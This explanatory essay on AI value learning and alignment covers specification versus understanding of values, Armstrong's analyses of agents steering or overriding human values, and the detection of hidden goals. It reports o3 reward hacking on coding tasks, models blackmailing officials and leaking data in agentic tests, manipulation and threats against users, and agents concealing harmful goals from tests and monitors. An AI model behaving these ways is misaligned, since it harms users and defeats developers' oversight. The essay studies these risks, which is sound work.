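Barnett accepts that a system can understand human values without caring about them. He still thinks language models are good news, because developers also have to *specify* those values, by which he means having a function that tells them how good any outcome is. Understanding alone doesn't provide this, since a system that understands people's values might lie or stay silent when asked about them. He reads MIRI's researchers as having expected specification to be hard too. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He concluded that developers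 could soon use such a model's judgements of outcomes as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

He predicted that models would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and offered to bet on it. He also expected them to handle tasks like the one in *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In 2017, Nate Soares of MIRI had called that scene a fairly realistic picture of AI.

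Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected prediction to be the hard part. He argued that an AI's preferences have to capture all the complexity of human values, and that an accurate model of people's judgements doesn't make this happen. Another commenter explained why training might produce good predictions without good preferences. False beliefs make a system worse at many tasks, so training tends to correct them, but a system can predict the economy just as well whether or not it cares about human welfare.

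A third commenter objected that developers choose what training corrects, and can penalise bad conduct as often as factual errors. This is true, but training can penalise only conduct. If an AI has a goal its developers didn't intend and believes that behaving well will help it achieve that goal, it will behave well in training and keep the goal.

The two sides therefore disagree little about what Barnett predicted. His critics expect models to judge outcomes well, but they don't expect this to ensure good behaviour, especially in much more powerful systems. One critic grants that language models already care about people's preferences, and doubts only that this care will last under much stronger optimisation.

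A value function as good as human judgement may be good enough for giving advice but not for an AI to maximise. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in a thousand and gives each of those plans its highest score. Someone who asks about a single plan will get a sound answer 99.9% of the time, but a program that searches 10,000 plans for the highest score will almost certainly pick one that the model has misjudged. The Atari agents that stalled to collect learned rewards exploited errors of this kind.

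### Models that act against their own judgement

Some language models already do things that they describe as wrong. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI model, sometimes cheated on programming tasks to get a higher score. When METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. It also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts at a task that METR presented as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, though it could probably tell that the situation was contrived.

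A model's answer after it acts may not reflect what influenced the action. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, made a more careful comparison with 248 situations in which breaking a moral norm would bring some advantage. In separate conversations, a model judged what a character should do and played that character, choosing how to act. One character, Dana, works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

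In about one in five of the situations that passed the study's screening, this model took the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often when the situation no longer offered an advantage. Part of the gap between its judgements and its actions may arise because the model could reason before judging but had to act at once. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved closer to its judgements.

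The gap also depended on training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed it, but the test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same underlying network. Knowing what is right was therefore not enough to make a model do it, but developers could affect whether it did. Reasoning was also a less reliable safeguard than it first seemed, because it still moved OLMo-3 towards following a written rule when doing so would harm someone who was absent.

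Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, are more pessimistic about reasoning. Across 4,941 scenarios, they found that the dialogue models wrote remained inconsistent with their stated values even when the models reasoned explicitly. Both results can be right, because writing dialogue gives a model many more ways to depart from a value than choosing from a short list does.

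Like language models, people don't always act on the values they report. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten language models and 55 people reported with the values they showed when choosing how to respond to requests for advice. The correlation was 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. A mismatch between stated and enacted values is therefore weak evidence that a system has some alien goal of its own.

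An AI may not need to share all of people's values to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motivations that matter most are those that make an AI reject opportunities for rogue behaviour. These motivations concern the AI's actions, so it wouldn't have to want the same long-term future as people. Developers would have less to instil, but the motivations would have to hold in every dangerous situation the AI actually met.

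### Steering what one learns

Some designs make an AI care about whatever it learns that people value, which may give it a reason to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that thinks its programmers are equally likely to want cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask them first which they want. Each cake is worth 1 if cake is right, and each death is worth 1 if death is right.

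| How the agent evaluates its choice | Asks first | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, undecided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have when it acts | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have, when it knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| The same, but it can make three cakes or one death | 3 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it stays undecided and produces three of whatever is easier, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In the first row, it expects to act on the answer but counts the result at only half its value because it still judges by its undecided values, so it avoids asking. The second row corrects this mistake, so the agent asks.

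A problem remains in the third row. The agent already knows its programmers will say "cake", but doesn't count this as a reason to value cake until it hears the answer. By not asking, it can stay uncertain and cause three deaths. In the fourth row, cake is easier, so the agent would give up almost 1.5 units of value to get someone to say "cake".

To remove the incentive, Armstrong proposes a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*:

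E[ P(C(u)) | a ] = P(C(u)), for every utility function u and action a

C(u) means that u is the right utility function. The left side is the probability that the agent expects, on average, to assign to C(u) after taking action a. Asking may move the agent's probability for C(u) from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but only if the agent considers both answers equally likely. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already be certain that cake is right, so it would bake one cake whether or not it asked.

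This condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without advice, it expects 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the harder one, it expects only 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet cake and death each still have a probability of one half, which satisfies the condition. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h as well:

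E[ P(C(u)) | h, a ] = P(C(u) | h)

Given that cake is easier, for example, the agent must already believe that death is right, and it gains nothing by refusing to listen. He did not know how to build an agent that meets this requirement and thought it might be too strict.

A robot in an assistance game meets the condition if its model of the human is accurate. It treats her values as a fact it can't change and her answers as evidence about that fact, so it would learn little from an answer it had prompted with a leading question. If it mistakenly gave every answer the same weight, it could gain by choosing questions that led her to give answers it could easily satisfy. Armstrong also mentions asking people when they are tired, and bribing or threatening them. Training can favour steering even if the system doesn't plan it, as it did with the chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users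 for approval.

His other proposal compensates the agent for any change in its values. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it does not switch)

plus a constant from earlier switches. Suppose it expects 10 from its old values and 4 from the new ones. After switching it expects 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, so it has no reason to prevent or encourage the change. But it also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and might dismantle it for parts, much like Carey's robot with the off switch. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

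### When help becomes control

An AI can also change what a person does rather than what she says. In an appendix to their paper on irrational agents, Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. A manipulative advertisement does this mildly, and drugs or coercive brain surgery could do it completely. Afterwards, she may have new values and be pursuing them well, or she may have her old values and no longer be acting on them, and her behaviour is consistent with both.

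An AI that gives the first description even a small probability may gain by overriding her. Suppose her real goal is difficult, and the best she can do is 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI could make her pursue an easy goal instead, on which she would score 100, while her score on the original goal would fall to 9. If the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the new goal would really be hers, overriding her is worth

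0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55

which is more than 10. The AI gains whenever this probability is above about 1.1%. The calculation works because the AI can choose the new goal, and it can pick one that is very easy to satisfy.

If the person makes mistakes, the AI can gain by overriding her even when it is certain of her goals. A machine that took over the losing chess player's moves would win more games for him. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot should sometimes disobey an irrational human.

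Their definition has no neutral starting point, so an AI that leaves a person's mistakes uncorrected also counts as overriding her. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. The chess player may want to win by his own moves, in which case the machine has taken away what he wanted. A reward function could include this wish, but the machine would have to infer it from more than wins and losses.

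### Help, persuasion, bargaining and threats

An AI can use a person's values against them without changing those values. At the lunch counter, Alice chose vegetables either because she liked them or because she wanted to feel well in the afternoon. Suppose the café has an AI that has worked out which is true, and that one unit of reward is worth £1 to Alice. The table uses the same numbers as before, and the percentages assume β = 1.

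| What the AI does | If Alice eats for her health | If Alice likes vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| **Help:** offers a new ice cream that leaves her feeling well | She takes it 88% of the time, and gains 2 when she does | She usually keeps her vegetables |
| **Persuasion:** falsely says the ordinary ice cream leaves her feeling well | She takes it 88% of the time, and loses 2 when she does | The lie makes no difference |
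| **Bargaining:** adds almost £2 to the price of the new ice cream | It is still slightly better for her than the vegetables | The vegetables are still better for her |
| **Threat:** demands £3 and threatens to ruin her afternoon | Paying is better if she thinks the threat is more than 75% likely to be real | She has no reason to pay |

The help and the lie both work because the AI knows that she cares about her afternoon. A persuader changes what she believes about her options, and her goal determines which false belief will change her choice. A bargainer needs to know how much better a deal is for her than her next best option, because that is the most it can charge. The café creates a gain for her and then keeps nearly all of it. A threat works if she expects to lose more by refusing than by paying. Her afternoon is worth £4, so the expected loss from refusing exceeds £3 once the threat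 is more than 75% likely to be real.

A more accurate model of Alice's goals would make all four actions more effective, but it would not make the AI more likely to choose to help.

Some evidence suggests that language models will make threats. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests by Lynch and colleagues in which models acted as agents under conflicting goals, for instance after a company changed direction. In some cases, models from every developer tested blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material to competitors, although they had scored well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgement. These tests don't measure how much a better model of the target's goals would have helped the agents. Researchers could measure this by giving the same negotiator or persuader different amounts of information about the other side's goals and comparing the outcomes.

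### When the observed agent has something to hide

If the café charges Alice more because she cares about her health, she has a reason to hide this. She might order vegetables and show no interest in the new ice cream. An assistant trying to help her would then also learn less about her, unless it knew why she was hiding her preference.

If an agent hides its goal by acting as if it had a different one, its behaviour is about equally likely under both goals, so even long observation hardly changes the odds between them. Similarly, no number of steps towards A in the corridor could show whether the agent's goal was A or D.

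Suppose developers think a system has a 10% chance of having a harmful goal. Suppose also that a system with a harmless goal passes every test, and one that has a harmful goal and doesn't hide it fails 5% of tests. After 100 passes, the probability of a harmful goal is below 0.1%. But if half of systems with harmful goals hide them perfectly, the probability falls only to about 5.3%, and further passes will hardly lower it. Language models sometimes behave differently when they infer that someone is monitoring them, according to work that Reblitz-Richardson cites. The developers' estimate of how many systems would hide a harmful goal can therefore matter more than the number of tests.

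An agent has a reason to hide its goal if it expects to gain more later than it gives up by behaving well now. To hide its goal convincingly, it has to know what an agent with the approved goal would do. Better knowledge of human values therefore makes it easier for an AI to act on those values, and also easier to pretend to hold them. This makes a model's good answers to ethical questions weaker evidence about its goals.

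Other evidence is harder for the agent to control. An auditor can search its training data or examine its activations, though audits of models with planted objectives show that these methods still miss a lot. A failed test is also informative, because an agent hiding a harmful goal tries to avoid failing. But harmless systems make mistakes too, so developers have to judge whether a failure was an accident.

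Developers' responses to failures can also make later tests less informative. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. If the monitor then catches less cheating, the developers can't tell from this alone whether the model is cheating less or hiding it better. METR considered it fortunate that o3 usually described its cheating openly, because this made the problem easier to notice.
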